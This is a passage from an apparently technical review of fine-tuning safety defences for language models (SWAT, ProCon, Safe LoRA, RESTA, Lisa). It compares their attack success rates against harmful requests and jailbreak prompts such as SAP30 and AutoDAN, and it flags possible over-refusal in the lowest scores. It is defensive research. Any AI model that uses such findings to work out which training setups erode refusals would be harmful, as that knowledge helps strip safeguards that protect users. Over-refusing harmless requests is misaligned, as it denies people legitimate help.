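Adding safety examples to the training data worked better than SWAT against plain harmful requests, but worse against the attack prompts in SAP30. With safety examples, the model answered 4.6% of the plain requests in AdvBench and CatQA, compared with about 21% under SWAT. The SAP30 prompts succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 23% under SWAT. A company worried mainly about ordinary users making plain harmful requests might prefer the safety examples, which are also easier to use.

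SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers, lost about a quarter of the improvement in task accuracy, and more than half on GSM8K. SPPFT's developers had found little such loss, but they mostly trained on general conversation, and reasoning problems probably depend more on the frozen layers. Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update, lost over a third of the improvement on the reasoning data.

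Lisa's result in Du's experiment is weak evidence against the method, because the settings may not have suited it. Lisa alternates between safety training and task training, yet the model ended up 26 points worse than with no defence. Du and colleagues conclude that Lisa is fragile, but they don't report the strength of its penalty or the safety data they used. *SafeTuneBed* tested Lisa on the same Llama 2 model at learning rates ten to twenty times lower. On harmless data, its ASR on AdvBench reached at most 39%, somewhat worse than ordinary LoRA. With 30% harmful examples in Alpaca, Lisa was clearly better than LoRA, at 18.6% against 38.5%.

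Seth and colleagues provide some outside support for the poor results of Lisa and SPPFT. Using a different recipe and newer models, they found that both barely improved on undefended training.

### Contaminated data

With 100 harmful examples in the data, the ASR was 53.36% with SWAT, higher than with Safe LoRA, mixed-in safety examples or either version of RESTA. Du and colleagues describe SWAT's safety as comparable to that of the other methods and stress that it reduced accuracy less. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 0.4 points with SWAT and by 1.6 to 2.2 points with the methods that had lower ASRs. On 500 questions, that is two fewer correct answers with SWAT and eight to eleven fewer with the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

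Here too, SWAT does better on GPT-4o's scores than on ASR, ranking second behind Safe LoRA. But by either measure, little protection remained against plain requests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SWAT lowered ASR from 60.0% to 50.0% on AdvBench and from 58.2% to 56.4% on CatQA. On SAP30, ASR fell from 83.6% to 31.8%, which accounts for 63% of the improvement in the average. Without SAP30, SWAT's average gain would be six points.

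This fits the earlier evidence that modules which tolerate zeroing can still be unsafe to train on harmful examples. SWAT's warm-up uses the same contaminated data as the main phase, so it also trains the robust modules to comply with harmful requests. Du and colleagues could test this by removing the harmful examples from the warm-up only. This would not be a practical defence, because a customer who could identify those examples would remove them from both phases, but the experiment would show where the protection fails.

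### Combining SWAT with other defences

SWAT changes only the order of training, so it is easy to combine with a defence that changes the data or repairs the finished model. Du and colleagues added the 1,000 safety examples, RESTA with DARE, or both to SWAT. The table shows the resulting ASR in percent.

| Model and data | SWAT alone | With safety examples | With RESTA and DARE | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
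| Llama 2 7B | 27.82 | 24.82 | 16.79 | 15.85 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 29.18 | 13.82 | 19.70 | 11.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, contaminated | 53.36 | 32.00 | 38.91 | 18.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.37 | 11.03 | 36.67 | broken model |
| Qwen2 7B | 55.87 | 20.91 | 42.24 | 14.34 |

The gains are large, and on Qwen2 the full combination brought the attack success rate below its original 18.91%. Except in the broken model, task accuracy stayed within about two points of the accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning.

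It is less clear how much SWAT contributes to these results. On Llama 2, Du and colleagues also tested the safety examples without SWAT, and adding SWAT lowered ASR by a further 10 points on the reasoning data and 14 on the contaminated data. They don't report that comparison for Llama 3 or Qwen2. On Qwen2, SWAT alone lowered ASR by 13 points and adding the safety examples lowered it by another 35, so most of the protection there probably comes from the examples. They also didn't test any model with safety examples and RESTA but without SWAT, so SWAT's contribution to the last column can't be judged.

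Adding a defence did not always help. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on reasoning data, adding safety examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by three points but raised the harm score assigned by GPT-4o from 1.68 to 1.99. The model became safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to the CompObj and AutoDAN attacks.

On Llama 3, RESTA with DARE made SWAT slightly worse. When the training data also included safety examples, the merge left the model unable to produce language. Du and colleagues blame the instability of simple merging. A weaker safety vector might have avoided this, as it did in Seth and colleagues' medical case.

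The tests of SWAT and of the combinations include no harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they don't measure needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues warned of such refusals, and the 1,000 safety examples used here make up 5.7% of the data, nearly twice the share they found to be enough. Some of the lowest ASRs in the table may therefore come from models that refuse too much.

### ProCon, a second warm-up method

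In September 2025, Du and colleagues proposed another defence, ProCon (short for projection constraint), in their paper on the refusal direction. It uses the penalty on hidden states mentioned earlier, which is designed to stop that direction from rotating during fine-tuning.

Let $r^{(l)}$ be the original refusal direction in layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and let $x_j^{(l)}$ be the hidden state of the $j$-th answer token in a training example. The projection

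$$z_j^{(l)}=r^{(l)\top}x_j^{(l)}$$

measures how far that hidden state lies along the refusal direction. ProCon records each projection $z_{j,0}^{(l)}$ before training starts and then minimises

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\left|z_j^{(l)}-z_{j,0}^{(l)}\right|$$

averaged over the training examples. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a hidden state starts at (1, 2), so its projection is 2.2. If training moves it to (2, 1), the projection becomes 2.0 and the penalty is 0.2. If training moves it to (1.8, 1.4) instead, the projection is still 2.2 and the penalty is 0. The model can therefore change its hidden states at right angles to the refusal direction without penalty.

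The penalty doesn't guarantee a stable refusal direction, because hidden states can still move at right angles to that direction without changing their projections onto it. Say the average hidden state is (1, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones, so the refusal direction, which is the difference between them, is (1, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmless average to (0, −1) without changing any projections, the penalty is zero, but the difference becomes (1, 1), a rotation of 45°. In experiments, ProCon did reduce the rotation in all three models.

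A light penalty throughout training ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) reduced ASR without hurting task performance, while a strong one ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) reduced it further but lowered accuracy. Du and colleagues therefore apply the strong penalty only in a warm-up phase, when the direction rotates fastest, and then switch to ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up changed ASR by only about three points and sometimes increased it.

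ProCon and SWAT have the same two-phase structure but restrict the warm-up differently. SWAT trains only some modules, while ProCon trains all the attention modules and limits how the hidden states can move. The table compares their ASRs, in percent. "Early" means the version with a strong penalty during the warm-up.

| Model | Ordinary | SWAT | ProCon, light | ProCon, early | SWAT with safety examples | ProCon, early, with safety examples |
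|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.18 | 27.82 | 28.82 | 20.49 | 24.82 | 12.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.30 | 31.37 | 62.70 | 37.88 | 11.03 | 9.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.09 | 55.87 | 36.27 | 33.52 | 20.91 | 17.58 |
| Llama 2 7B, contaminated | 67.06 | 53.36 | 55.97 | 39.82 | 32.00 | 15.21 |

Without safety examples, ProCon's early version beat SWAT on Llama 2 and by a wide margin on Qwen2, but lost to it on Llama 3. Task accuracy was about the same for both. With safety examples, ProCon had the lower ASR in every comparison, though its lead of two to three points on Llama 3 and Qwen2 is too small to mean much. In the ProCon paper, Du and colleagues write that SWAT's effectiveness depends on the model. The version of the SWAT paper published in 2026 does not use ProCon as a baseline.

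The two methods also needed warm-ups of different lengths. ProCon took about four epochs for both Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2, and roughly half as many when the data included safety examples. The group suggests that Qwen2 needs longer because its alignment was weaker at the start. For SWAT, they had linked the length to the share of robust modules, and Llama 3 needed a long warm-up. Both explanations are guesses based on three models, and Llama 3's different behaviour under the two methods suggests that neither is complete.

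ProCon's results are evidence that holding hidden states in place along the refusal direction protects refusals. They are weaker evidence that rotation of the direction causes the damage, because the penalty may also work by limiting how much training changes the model in general. Testing a penalty of the same strength along a random direction would help to separate these explanations. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cautions that the length and angle of a direction don't establish that it causes refusal. It tests whether the direction does so by removing it from the model's hidden states at each stage of training and measuring how many refusals disappear.

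*RefusalGuard* (2026) also attributes the loss of safety to movement along refusal-related directions. Its defence freezes the original weights, learns edits to the hidden states, and discourages edits along a small set of these directions.

ProCon's penalty worked best when Du and colleagues applied it in every layer. On Llama 2, a light penalty in the last layer alone gave an ASR of 48.33%, compared with 28.82% when applied in all layers. Lu and colleagues had found the last layer sufficient, but they penalised any change to the hidden states of harmful prompts. ProCon penalises change along only one direction, and only on the training examples, which are mostly harmless.

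### Whether the training settings exaggerate the problem

Ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is heavy training for this field. Seth and colleagues, who also used LoRA, trained for one epoch at a tenth of that rate. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests robustness with one epoch on GSM8K at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Kim and colleagues showed that poor settings can cause much of the loss of safety, so a defence may look good partly because the ordinary training it is compared with is unnecessarily damaging.

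The maths results suggest that Du and colleagues' experiments somewhat exaggerate the safety damage from ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, their Llama 2 answered 24.6% of the plain AdvBench requests, up from 1.8%. Seth and colleagues saw refusals fall by no more than 5.6 percentage points after maths training. But Du and colleagues say they mixed general dialogues into their task data. If they did so here, those Alpaca examples could explain part of the difference.

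*SafeTuneBed* allows a closer comparison, because it used Llama 2 7B Chat and a nearly identical list of refusal phrases. After ordinary LoRA training on harmless data, its ASR on AdvBench was between about 12% and 25%, depending on the task. Du's figure of 30.9% on the reasoning data is somewhat higher, so the heavy settings probably worsen a problem that would exist without them.

Training settings matter for judging SWAT. Du and colleagues report that SWAT had a lower ASR than ordinary training throughout the ten epochs, so the benefit isn't confined to the end of a long run. However, they did not search for the settings for ordinary training that give the best safety at the same task accuracy. If a lower learning rate or fewer epochs also brought Llama 2 to 66% accuracy, with an ASR of 30%, there would be little reason to use SWAT, because the extra warm-up and the search for robust modules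 would lower the ASR by only two points.

### Repeated runs and replication

Du and colleagues report no random seeds, error bars or repeated runs for the SWAT scores. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety scores even after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. The choice of prompts also creates a margin of error of about four points either way in SWAT's average on Llama 2, given how many prompts the test used. The real margin is probably larger, because prompts built from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

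SWAT had a lower ASR than ordinary fine-tuning in all seven comparisons (the six in the first table and the one on contaminated data), by 13 to 40 points. This is very unlikely to be due to chance. But its smaller leads, of 7 points over mixed-in safety examples and 4 points over Safe LoRA on GSM8K, could disappear in another run.

No group outside Du's appears to have published a rerun of SWAT. The ProCon paper repeats SWAT's scores to the second decimal, so it is not a rerun either. *MoGU V2* (2025), also from this group, again trains for ten epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and compares against several of the same baselines, so the setup has had little outside scrutiny.

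The survey by Huang and colleagues lists the first version of SWAT, and *Surgery* (2026), another defence, cites a later one. *SafeTuneBed* also cites SWAT, but its experiments cover only ordinary LoRA, Lisa, Vaccine and Safe LoRA. Seth and colleagues' library lists some twenty defences that act during fine-tuning, including SPPFT, Lisa and *Surgery* but not SWAT.

Replication would not be difficult, because Du and colleagues have released their code and trained models, and Seth and colleagues designed their library so that others can add a training method without rebuilding the tests. The most useful replication would use newer models, since Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 all date from 2024 or earlier. It would also tune the ordinary baseline first, repeat each run with several seeds, and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.
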